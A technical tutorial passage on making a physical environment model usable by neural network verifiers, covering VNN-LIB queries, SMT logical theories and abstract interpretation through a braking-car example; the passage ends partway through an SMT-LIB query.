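# Making an environment model usable by neural network verifiers: the logical theories of SMT solvers and the domains of abstract interpretation

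## What a verifier is asked, and where the environment comes in

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given range. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, where the usual requirement is that a slightly altered picture keeps its label. But networks also steer vehicles and set drug doses, where the requirement concerns something outside the network, such as a distance, a speed, or a drug's concentration in the blood. To prove that this kind of requirement holds, the verifier needs an environment model, which is a mathematical description of how the world changes in response to the network's outputs. Control engineers call it the plant. Verifiers can handle only some kinds of mathematics, and equations of motion often have to be converted into a form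 they accept.

### Networks and properties

For a verifier, a network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines this function layer by layer. Each layer has a weight matrix A, a list of biases b and an activation function f, and it turns an input x into f(Ax + b), which it passes to the next layer. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Some layers, usually the last, apply no activation function.

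The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines that meet at zero. A network of many ReLU neurons divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Even so, it can be hard to tell what a network computes. Bollig compares two networks of the same shape, each with three hidden neurons. One computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and has no obvious description.

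A network can be as small as one neuron. Let its inputs be the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, and the speed v of a car, in metres per second. Let its output u be the braking:

u = ReLU(3v − d)

At d = 8 and v = 4 it brakes with u = 4. At d = 10 and v = 2 the sum inside is −4, so it does not brake.

Verification deals with statements of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this". Broader claims, such as that a classifier recognises cats, can't be proved because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. For the braking neuron, one true property is that if d is at most 9 and v is at least 3.5, then u is at least 1.5.

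Infinitely many inputs meet that precondition, so running the network on each one cannot prove the property. Verifiers instead search for a violation, which is an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. The property holds exactly when no violation exists. In logical terms, a formula is valid if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make the negation true. The field's annual competition uses the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each specification there describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. This convention gives the search a definite target, because a violation is a single input that anyone can check by running the network on it. For example, the input d = 8, v = 4 disproves the claim that u never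 exceeds 3.

### Case analysis and sets

There are two main ways to conduct the search. One uses an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula over numbers or other data true. The user, or a tool on the user's behalf, writes the network as a formula. For a ReLU with input z and output y, Bollig's formula amounts to

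(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

and the network as a whole is a long "and" of such pieces. Once the solver has picked one side of the "or" for every neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and it can solve those exactly. If they have no solution, it goes back and tries another combination. The claim that u never exceeds 3 needs two cases. With 3v − d ≤ 0 the braking is zero and there is no violation. With 3v − d > 0 a violation requires 3v − d > 3, and d = 8, v = 4 supplies one.

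Verification is difficult because ReLUs can be active or inactive in so many combinations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark made of nine ReLU networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The 100 ReLUs in each network allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most of these in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is quick on every network.

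Abstract interpretation computes with whole sets of values, using simple shapes that contain every value that can occur. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 to analyze ordinary programs. For example, three short calculations bound u for the infinitely many inputs with d between 8 and 10 and v between 2 and 4: 3v lies between 6 and 12, so 3v − d lies between −4 and 4, and u lies between 0 and 4.

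However, the shapes also contain values that never occur. For example, a speed between 2 and 4 and a braking between 0 and 4 allow the pair v = 4, u = 0, but the actual network always brakes with at least 2 at a speed of 4. If a requirement fails only for impossible pairs like this one, the method finds no proof even though the requirement is true. *VeriFlow* (2024) describes SMT-based tools as precise and able to return counterexamples but slow to prove anything, and abstract interpretation as fast at proving things but sometimes inconclusive and unable to return counterexamples.

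### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false of the model. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown". Unsoundness is more serious, because an unsound verifier can return "proved" for a car that crashes.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define completeness slightly differently, as returning "true" for every true property, and they observe that completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program can search for counterexamples by trial and error and answer "true" whenever it finds none. This program is complete because it never misses a true property, but its "true" proves nothing. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works somewhat similarly. It samples the network, estimates the output range from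 the samples, and may report "unsatisfiable" on that basis. Its own description calls such results high-confidence but unsound. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues set out show how the field weighs soundness against completeness. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

"Sound" and "complete" also describe formulas, which can confuse readers. In Albarghouthi's usage, an encoding of a network is sound if it captures all of the network's behaviour and complete if it adds no other behaviour.

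Completeness is attainable in principle for feed-forward ReLU networks. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every property that combines ReLU networks with linear inequalities, though it may take too long to be practical. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) suggests that completeness is unattainable because a network is a program and, by Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide the non-trivial properties of programs in general. That goes too far, because a feed-forward network has no loops and always stops. The paper is right, however, that abstract interpretation gives up completeness in exchange for speed.

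Many current tools combine the two approaches, so *VeriFlow*'s contrast still explains the techniques but no longer sorts the leading tools into two groups. The 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses set-based reasoning to compute linear bounds on the network's output. Where the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the problem, either by dividing the input set or by fixing a neuron to one side of its kink, and computes new bounds on each part. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that this method, called branch and bound, is how verifiers built on such bounds recover completeness. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, has the architecture of an SMT solver but uses an abstraction of the network to rule out cases that cannot contain a counterexample. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a tool that began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, a decision procedure for ReLU networks,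 and now also runs abstract interpretation.

### Why the network alone is not enough

One much-studied neural network advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft by choosing the action with the lowest score. Albarghouthi quotes a property that researchers have checked on it, which is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1500 if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying far more slowly than the pilot's own aircraft. This property is useful, but it covers only the score. Whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on how the pilot responds, how fast the aircraft climbs, and what the network advises next from the new position. The VerticalCAS requirement accounts for these factors. In VerticalCAS, the network issues advice every second, the pilot chooses an acceleration compatible with it, and the aircraft must never be within 100 feet of each other vertically and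 500 feet horizontally at the same time.

Open-loop verification checks a neural network by itself. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) state in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that it cannot justify the safety of a controlled system, because it leaves out the physics and the feedback. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery controller, makes the same point about safety over time.

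The alternative is to verify the closed loop, that is, the network and its environment model together, each feeding the other. Write x for the state, the list of numbers that describes the situation at a given moment. The network π reads the state and returns an action, and the environment model f takes the state and the action and returns the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) remark in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that control problems usually require checking an expression in which the network is only one part. Since f and π are both sequences of arithmetic operations, a verifier can treat the combination as one larger function, but only if it can handle the operations in f, which is an important condition. Closed-loop verification remains the smaller field. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 network competition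 and four in its closed-loop counterpart, which Sasaki and colleagues report.

### A car that has to slow down

Put the braking neuron in a car. The distance d to the obstacle is somewhere in [8, 10] and the speed v somewhere in [2, 4]. The network sets u = ReLU(3v − d), and half a second later the distance and speed are

d′ = d − 0.5v

v′ = v − 0.5u − 0.05v²

The requirement is v′ ≤ 3.

The last term of the speed equation is drag, a deceleration of 0.1v² acting for half a second. This is far more than the air resistance on a real car, so that the effect is visible in hand arithmetic. The form is standard, and the cruise-control benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues' report also has a drag term in v². Both equations follow the general pattern used by Akinwande and colleagues, where the next state is the present state plus the time step times a rate of change. The physics contributes −v to the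 rate for distance and −0.1v² to the rate for speed, and the controller contributes −u to the rate for speed.

A few trial runs give a feel for the numbers:

| d | v | u | d′ | v′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.55 |

All five runs meet the requirement, but they don't prove that runs from other points in the rectangle will. The run from the midpoint ends up faster than the run from any of the four corners, so checking only the corners can't replace a proof for the whole rectangle.

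The environment matters even though the network never changes. At d = 10 and v = 3.3, the sum 3v − d is −0.1, so the network does not brake. With drag, the car slows to about 2.76. Without drag, it stays at 3.3 and violates the requirement. Every open-loop property of the neuron is the same in both cases, including the one about braking with at least 1.5.

A proof about the first half-second does not carry over to the next, because feedback can take the car outside the ranges the example began with. From d = 8 and v = 4, the car moves to d′ = 6 and v′ = 1.2, which is outside those ranges.

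Two features of this small system make the proof awkward. The kink in the ReLU falls inside the rectangle, since 3v − d runs from −4 to 4, so describing the braking takes two linear formulas, one for each side of the kink. SMT solvers handle such cases well. The slope of the squared drag term changes continuously with speed, from −0.2 at v = 2 to −0.4 at v = 4, so no finite list of linear cases reproduces it exactly. Teuber and colleagues found in 2024 that off-the-shelf network verifiers accepted only linear constraints. Newer versions accept many nonlinear operations, but a tool such as alpha-beta-CROWN does so by bounding each one between linear functions, which again admits values that never occur.

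To get a verdict on this car, a user has to make several decisions, each of which narrows the options for the next. The user must first write the requirement as a query the tool can read, here a search for a state in the rectangle with v′ > 3. The user then chooses the theory in which an SMT solver will reason, or the shapes that abstract interpretation will use. Whatever does not fit that choice must be converted, which here means the square and in a fuller model also continuous time or chance. The user must also decide whether the guarantee has to last half a second, the five seconds of the cruise-control benchmark, or a whole journey. Finally, the user must decide how far to trust the answer, since verifiers compute with rounded numbers and no real car obeys two short equations exactly.

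## State the requirement as a query the verifier accepts

The car's requirement is v′ ≤ 3, so the verifier has to search for a distance between 8 and 10 and a speed between 2 and 4 that lead to v′ > 3. Most neural network verifiers read a task like this from two files. One contains the trained network, usually in the standard ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. The other contains the constraints, usually in VNN-LIB, the query language of the field's annual competition. Neither file has an obvious place for the physics, because the ONNX file describes the network and the constraints can mention only numbers that the network receives or computes. The next speed v′ isn't one of these numbers, because it also depends on what the car does after the network has finished.

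### VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 takes its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, which puts each operator before its operands. The condition "the first input is at least 8" becomes (>= X0 8.0). Names beginning with X stand for network inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. A file is a list of assertions, and a violation is an input that makes all of them true.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) places the query language within quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. "Linear" means that an expression can add variables and multiply them by constants, but cannot multiply variables together. "Quantifier-free" means that a query cannot contain "for all" or "there exists". The verifier always searches for one input that satisfies the query, so the query has an implicit "there exists". To prove a property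 of all inputs, a user must therefore negate it by hand.

It is easy to negate a requirement incorrectly when it has more than one condition. Suppose the car must also end up at least 5 metres from the obstacle. The requirement is then "v′ ≤ 3 and d′ ≥ 5", and a violation is "v′ > 3 or d′ < 5". A user who reverses both inequalities but keeps the "and" is searching for a car that breaks both rules. The verifier may correctly find none, even though some cars break one of them.

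*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four faults in version 1.0 of the format. It has no formal grammar, and developers have implemented incompatible variants. It covers only one network with one input and one output, although some requirements compare two networks or use the same one twice. It has no number types, so users cannot state whether they mean the floating-point arithmetic that networks use, which rounds, or the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume. Finally, it has no formal semantics, or exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody can prove that a verifier answers the question in the file.

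VNN-LIB's lack of formal semantics is harder to fix than it would be for SMT-LIB. An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, but the meaning of a VNN-LIB query also depends on a separate ONNX network file, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation doesn't define convolution, a basic operation in image networks, mathematically. It describes convolution in one sentence, as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX properly, but it had not announced a release date by 2026.

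### VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 came out in December 2025, as Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The paper by Roy and colleagues, which sets out its theory, followed in May 2026. This is the braking requirement in the new format, leaving out an opening line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output U real [1]))

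(assert (and (>= X[0] 8.0) (<= X[0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 2.0) (<= X[1] 4.0)))
(assert (> X[1] (+ 3.0 (* 0.5 U[0]) (* 0.05 X[1] X[1]))))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is the distance d, X[1] is the speed v, and U[0] is the braking u. The first two assertions describe the rectangle of starting states. The last assertion is v′ > 3, with v − 0.5u − 0.05v² substituted for v′ and the terms rearranged to give v > 3 + 0.5u + 0.05v². The correct answer is "unsatisfiable", because v′ never exceeds about 2.78. It reaches that value at d = 10 and v = 3.33, where the network is just about to brake.

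An assertion can use addition, subtraction, multiplication and negation. It can also use six comparisons, including "equal" and "not equal", and join conditions with "and" and "or". Conditions can't be negated with "not", so the user has to write v′ > 3 instead of "not v′ ≤ 3". There is also no division, square root or sine. Users can multiply by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4, but a turning car's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, which no assertion can express exactly.

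The new format also allows several networks in one query, which is useful for environment models. To follow the car for a second half-second, a user declares the network again:

```
(declare-network brake2 (equal-to brake)
  (declare-input X2 real [2])
  (declare-output U2 real [1]))

(assert (== X2[0] (- X[0] (* 0.5 X[1]))))
(assert (== X2[1] (- X[1] (+ (* 0.5 U[0]) (* 0.05 X[1] X[1])))))
```

In a complete file, all declarations come before all assertions. Equalities now express the two equations of motion, linking the first copy's inputs and output to the second copy's inputs. The state after half a second now has a name, X2, because it is a network input. "Equal-to" means that both declarations refer to the same network file, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. "Isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network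 before and after retraining.

A query can also refer to values inside a network. For the braking neuron, a user could declare the ReLU's input, 3v − d, as a hidden variable and assert that it is negative. The verifier would then search only states in which the car does not brake.

Each declaration includes a number type, such as float32 or int32, and everything in a sum or comparison must have the same type. The standard does not convert between types, even where conversion would be safe, such as from float16 to float32. By using the type "real", as the braking query does, the user allows the verifier to assume the network computes exactly, without rounding, and accepts that the verdict may be wrong about the network that actually runs. A query that uses "real" anywhere must use it everywhere. Roy and colleagues included the type because many existing verifiers already make this assumption,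 and they did not want to declare them all non-compliant.

To handle ONNX, Roy and colleagues define what they call a network theory, a list of what a network format must supply before a query about it has a meaning, including its number types and the function that a network computes at each node. Each version of ONNX would have its own list, so a change to ONNX would not require a new version of VNN-LIB. They also wrote the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent with each other. This makes the query language exact, but a query's full meaning still depends on a definition of ONNX that the working group has not finished.

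### What the tools accept

A query can follow the grammar and still be useless to most verifiers. According to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, NNV, a verifier for MATLAB, extracts from the file a lower and an upper bound for each input, and linear conditions on the outputs that can be combined with "and" and "or". The allowed inputs therefore always form a box.

The braking query does not fit this form for two reasons. It contains a square, and it compares an input with an output, whereas NNV keeps conditions on inputs separate from conditions on outputs. The second problem would remain even if the car had no drag, because the condition would then be v > 3 + 0.5u. Almost any environment model has the second problem, because the next state depends on both the present state and the network's output.

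Queries must often be linear. *Verifying a specification*, a manual page for the query-generating tool Vehicle, gives x·x > 2 and x·y > 2 as examples of conditions the tool does not allow. The drag term 0.05v² is like the first example because it multiplies a variable by itself. Terms like x·y appear whenever two changing quantities are multiplied, as when a car's braking force depends on both the pedal and the grip of the road.

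According to the same page, verifiers often do not accept "or", so the user or a tool has to split the query. For the car with two rules, one query would contain v′ > 3 and another d′ < 5, and the car would pass only if both were unsatisfiable. The official VNN-LIB parser for Python helps by rewriting a condition as a list of alternatives, each containing only "and". It can also convert a version 2.0 query into the form that earlier competitions used.

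SMT-LIB handles differences between tools by defining logics, which are named subsets of the language. One is QF_LRA, quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, which Cordeiro and colleagues matched to VNN-LIB 1.0. VNN-LIB 2.0 defines its own logics and theories, which Daggitt describes as SMT-LIB-style subsets that different verifiers may support. It also defines a "supports" command, with which a verifier reports its capabilities, for instance that it takes only one network per query. Roy and colleagues wanted developers to be able to adopt the new format without first adding support for several networks, hidden layers or nonlinear arithmetic.

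The VNN-LIB Solver Database, which appeared in 2026, collects these reports. Its scripts install each registered verifier, run the command, record the answer and delete the verifier. Users can search the records for the features they need. The example in the documentation searches for tools that accept networks with convolution and the arithmetic labelled POLY, presumably short for polynomial. The braking query needs polynomial arithmetic but no convolution. A matching tool should be able to read the query, but the database does not record whether the tool can solve it in reasonable time.

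### Variables the network never sees

Engineers often state requirements in quantities that the network does not receive directly. A braking network might take d/10 and v/4 as inputs, because networks tend to train better on numbers of similar size. Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap. The user closes it here by replacing d with 10 times the first input and v with 4 times the second, so d ≥ 8 becomes a lower bound of 0.8 on the first input.

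Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, work through a slightly harder case. A network f takes two numbers and returns one, and the user wants to know whether there are positive numbers a0 and a1 for which f(a0 + a1, a0 − a1) is positive. In SMT-LIB, the user can declare a0 and a1 as variables, declare the network's inputs x0 and x1 and its output y as well, and assert the links between them:

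x0 = a0 + a1

x1 = a0 − a1

VNN-LIB has names only for x0, x1 and y, so somebody has to solve the equations for a0 and a1 first. Adding them gives x0 + x1 = 2a0, and subtracting them gives x0 − x1 = 2a1. The query that remains is

0.5(x0 + x1) > 0 and 0.5(x0 − x1) > 0 and y > 0

If the verifier answers with x0 = 4 and x1 = 2, the user can recover a0 = 3 and a1 = 1.

Daggitt and colleagues explain that the restriction is deliberate. Most verifiers use abstract interpretation to handle large networks, which calculates from the network's inputs to its outputs and has no way to include a variable outside the network.

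Vehicle is a language in which users can write "for all" and "there exists" and apply networks to expressions. Its compiler automatically does the algebra needed to turn these statements into verifier queries. It first turns each "for all" into a search for a violation. It then gives every use of a network its own input and output variables, solves for the user's variables, and substitutes the solutions. Finally, it combines uses of a network that must have the same input, since each extra copy can make verification much harder. The compiler turned the ten standard properties of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, into 42 queries in about half a second.

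The algebra can be slow because general methods for solving linear equations take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. Even a small image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Vehicle therefore tries to solve for a whole image at once and turns to individual pixels only when that fails. In tests on two common kinds of property with between 100 and 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. When the researchers forced the compiler to work pixel by pixel, compiling one of the two kinds, robustness, quickly became impractical. They acknowledge that unusual specifications could still take far longer to compile.

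Some variables cannot be recovered. If f received only the sum a0 + a1, one equation would have to determine two unknowns, and the compiler would stop with an error. Environment models contain many such variables. Suppose a gust of wind adds an unknown amount w, between −0.1 and 0.1, to the car's next speed. The wind is not one of the network's inputs, so no equation connects w to them. The user can remove w here by assuming the worst gust, w = 0.1, and searching for v′ > 2.9 in still air. The car passes because its highest v′ in still air is 2.78. The worst case is harder to identify when several unknowns interact.

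### "For all" and "there exists"

A verifier can prove that a condition holds for all inputs, by searching for a violation and finding none, or that it holds for some input, by finding such an input. It cannot handle a requirement in which a "for all" and a "for some" depend on each other. The Vehicle manual gives the example "for every y there exists an x such that f(x) = y", meaning that the network can produce every possible output. Each y may need a different x, so finding a single input does not prove the requirement. Searching for a violation does not help either, because the verifier would have to find a y and then show that all x fail to produce it, which again combines "for some" with "for all".

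The order of "for all" and "there exists" in a sentence doesn't reliably show whether a verifier can accept the requirement. "For all x, f(x) ≥ 0.5, and there exists a y with f(y) ≥ 0.75" contains both phrases but causes no difficulty, because its two halves are independent and can become separate queries. But "for every y, it is not true that f(x) differs from y for all x" is logically equivalent to the forbidden example, even though it never mentions "there exists".

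Requirements about environments can naturally take this form. For example, a user might want to show that there is a speed, no higher than 4, at which the car brakes from every distance between 8 and 10. The user can remove the alternation by proposing a speed. At v = 3.4, the network's sum is 10.2 − d, which is at least 0.2 for every distance in the range, so a verifier can confirm that the car always brakes. This works because one speed is enough for all the distances. "From every starting state, the car eventually stops" is harder because the stopping time varies with the starting state. If the user sets a limit of, say, ten steps, "eventually" becomes a list of ten alternatives joined by "or", and the inner "there exists" disappears.

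### Where to put the environment model

In the braking query at the start of this section, the user encoded the environment by replacing v′ with the expression that defines it, leaving only the network's inputs and output. This requires no change to the network file, and anyone can compare the assertion with the equation of motion. But the verifier must accept conditions that mix inputs with outputs, as well as products of variables, and Daggitt and colleagues note that few verifiers support nonlinear constraints.

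The user can instead merge the physics into the network file. A few extra layers after the braking neuron compute v − 0.5u − 0.05v², so that the file has d and v as its inputs and v′ as its output. With Y[0] as the name for that output, the condition for a violation shrinks to

```
(assert (> Y[0] 3.0))
```

Together with the bounds on d and v, this is the kind of query that NNV's documentation describes. The merged file also solves the problem of an unmeasured gust, because w can be a third input. The square is now in the network file instead of the query, so the verifier must support multiplication of two computed values in the network. Some verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN, support this.

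Roy and colleagues object to combining several networks into one file, first because the file the verifier checks is no longer the file that runs in the product. The same is true when the car's equations are merged into the network's file as extra layers. Somebody has to make sure that the network inside the merged file is still the deployed one and that the added layers contain the right equations, because the verifier will not detect a mistake in either. Their other objection is that the verifier cannot share bounds between copies of a network once they are all in one file. This matters when a merged file covers several time steps, because it contains a copy of the network for each step.

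Number types cause another problem. If the merged file uses float32, the equations of motion do too, and a verifier that models float32 arithmetic exactly will check a car whose speed is rounded after every operation. That rounding is accurate for the network, which runs on a computer, but not for the car's physical motion.

Another possibility is to leave the physics to a different tool, or to pencil and paper, and give the verifier a condition on the network alone. For the car, the argument has two parts. Below 3.6 metres per second drag is enough, since a car at 3.6 that does not brake slows to about 2.95, and slower cars finish slower still. From 3.6 to 4, drag alone leaves a speed of at most 3.2, so braking of at least 0.4 brings it down to 3 or less. The network therefore only has to satisfy this property: if v is at least 3.6, then u is at least 0.4. As a query, it is

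```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 8.0) (<= X[0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 3.6) (<= X[1] 4.0)))
(assert (< U[0] 0.4))
```

Every condition is now a bound on a single number, and the network file is unchanged. The query is unsatisfiable because the weakest braking in this range is 3 × 3.6 − 10 = 0.8. The car's safety then depends on two proofs, which must use the same condition. That condition may be stricter than necessary. A network that braked with only 0.1 at 3.6 metres per second would fail the query, although the car would be safe.

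A user who wants to keep the network and the physics in a single problem can use SMT-LIB instead of VNN-LIB. CAISAR, a platform that sends specifications to many verifiers, can translate an ONNX network into SMT-LIB. The user can then declare d′, v′ and the wind as ordinary variables and assert the equations of motion unchanged. The query contains a translation of the deployed network file, so the translation must be correct. The solver must also have a theory that covers the arithmetic in both the network and the equations.

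## Choose a logical theory for an SMT solver

An SMT solver can work on a formula only if its theories cover every operation in the formula. A theory specifies a kind of data, such as the real numbers, and the operations that a formula may apply to it, such as addition. The model of the braking car needs real numbers, a ReLU and the square of the speed. If it didn't need the square, a smaller theory would be enough, and the solver would usually finish sooner. Adding an unrestricted sine would make the theory so expressive that no algorithm could answer every query in it.

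### How the solver divides the work

Inside an SMT solver, a Boolean search proposes cases and a theory solver checks each one. The query about the network alone, from the end of the previous section, shows how they cooperate. It looks for a car with 8 ≤ d ≤ 10 and 3.6 ≤ v ≤ 4 that brakes with u < 0.4. If z stands for 3v − d, the braking neuron contributes

(z ≤ 0 and u = 0) or (z > 0 and u = z)

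The Boolean search treats each equation and inequality as simply true or false. It has to make one side of the "or" true, so it might begin with z ≤ 0 and u = 0. The theory solver then looks for values of d and v that satisfy all the resulting linear constraints. It finds none, because z is at least 0.8 in this range. It reports that v ≥ 3.6, d ≤ 10 and z ≤ 0 conflict, and the Boolean search records that they cannot all hold. The search then tries z > 0 and u = z. This makes u at least 0.8, which contradicts u < 0.4. No cases remain, so the query is unsatisfiable.

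Recording the clash saves little work here but a lot in a network with 100 ReLUs. If a clash involves the settings of only three ReLUs, recording it rules out an eighth of all the combinations.

When linear constraints contradict each other, there is always a short proof. Farkas's lemma guarantees that some of the inequalities, multiplied by suitable numbers and added together, give a false statement such as 0.8 ≤ 0. *Marabou 2.0* describes how the Marabou verifier can save these multipliers for every case it rules out. For 113 of 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, the saved proofs contained more than 1.46 million cases in total.

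### Linear real arithmetic

A formula in linear real arithmetic can describe any piecewise-linear function (one made of finitely many linear pieces) by joining linear constraints with "and" and "or". This covers environments, such as the braking car without drag, whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, even if the weights change when a quantity crosses a threshold. General-purpose solvers such as Z3, from Microsoft Research, and cvc5, from Stanford and the University of Iowa, fully support this theory.

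A general-purpose solver tends to split on one ReLU after another, which is slow for a network. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, delays the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output u to differ from max(0, z), where z is its input. If z = 2 and u = 0, for example, it changes one to match the other, which may create a mismatch at another neuron. It splits only on neurons that it has to repair repeatedly.

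Marabou, its successor, now uses a procedure called DeepSoI by default. DeepSoI adds up how far the piecewise-linear constraints are from being met and tries to reduce the total to zero, at which point it has found a violation of the property. If DeepSoI gets stuck, Marabou splits on the constraint with the most influence on the total.

The constraints that Marabou supports are useful for environments as well as networks. It handles ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping and lists of alternatives by exact case analysis. Clipping can describe a brake with a maximum force, sign can describe friction that always opposes the motion, and a list of alternatives can describe a road that is either wet or dry. Marabou replaces the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh with linear constraints, which it tightens when they admit a false counterexample. It also uses linear bounds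 for a product of two variables, but it does not tighten them in this way. The car's drag is such a product, so Marabou could prove the requirement only if its first bounds were tight enough.

Researchers have used Marabou on a real robot's navigation system to look for infinite loops, in which the robot keeps returning to the same state. They encoded several time steps, with a copy of the network for each, and required the last state to equal the first. Some of the loops Marabou found also occurred on the physical robot. Marabou often found a loop in under a second, but proving that there was none took longer. One such proof took 816 seconds, on a query that an early version of the tool had failed to finish within its one-hour limit.

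A requirement that combines many conditions with "and" and "or" is no harder in principle to verify than a bound on one output. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that any quantifier-free linear specification can be reduced to checking whether a single network output reaches zero.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

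Linear constraints joined only by "and" are easy, since algorithms can solve them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. ReLUs make the problem hard because they can act as switches. For x between 0 and 1, the equation

x = ReLU(2x − 1)

holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. A query can therefore contain true-or-false variables even though the theory has only real numbers. It can then state conditions such as "a or b or not c", which becomes a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1. Finding values that meet a list of such three-part conditions is the problem 3-SAT. It is NP-complete, so verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. It also belongs to NP itself, because if someone supplies the right side of every ReLU for a violation, an algorithm can check the remaining linear constraints in polynomial time.

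NP-completeness does not prove that a problem needs exponential time, because it is still unknown whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm (the P versus NP question). Researchers who wanted a stronger statement used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reports that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16, 2026, and the result has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. The running time can still grow faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

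The refutation does not make verifiers faster. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm in the same month, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm is an exhaustive search, and so saves no work, on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input. Users still have to expect that some networks will exceed any time limit, but this expectation comes from observing present tools, not from a theorem.

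### Whole numbers

Some quantities in an environment are whole numbers, such as a gear number, the length of a queue or the reading on a digital display. If the car's sensor reports the distance d in whole decimetres, rounded down, a formula can represent the reading as an integer variable m with the condition m ≤ 10d < m + 1.

A solver typically begins by treating m as a real number. If it finds a solution with m = 84.6, it splits the problem into m ≤ 84 and m ≥ 85 and solves each part again. Mixed-integer linear programming tools, which come from the field of optimization, use the same idea and can represent a ReLU with one extra variable. For the braking neuron, where z lies between −4 and 4, let a be 0 or 1 and require

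u ≥ 0, u ≥ z, u ≤ 4a, u ≤ z + 4(1 − a)

If a = 1, these conditions force u = z, and if a = 0, they force u = 0. The number 4 comes from the bounds on z, so this encoding needs a bound on every neuron's input. Loose bounds make solving slower. Marabou can translate a whole query this way and pass it to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program.

Linear integer arithmetic is decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every query correctly in finite time, and the quantifier-free problem is NP-complete. Allowing integer variables to be multiplied together makes the problem undecidable. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, showing that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution. This applies only when the integers are unbounded. If every variable has a finite range, as the gear number in a gearbox does, a solver can in principle try every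 combination.

### Polynomials and the braking car

Polynomial real arithmetic adds multiplication of variables, so it can express drag, kinetic energy and other products of changing quantities. It can also express some operations that are not polynomials. A formula can define the quotient q = a/b by q × b = a with b ≠ 0, and the square root r of x by r² = x with r ≥ 0. It can also represent a vehicle's heading by its sine s and cosine c, with s² + c² = 1, as long as the angle itself appears nowhere else.

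In SMT-LIB, the braking query is:

```
(set-logic QF_NRA)
(declare-const d Real)
(declare-const v Real)
(declare-const u Real)
(assert (and (<= 8.0 d) (<= d 10.0)))
(assert (and (<= 2.0 v) (<= v 4.0)))
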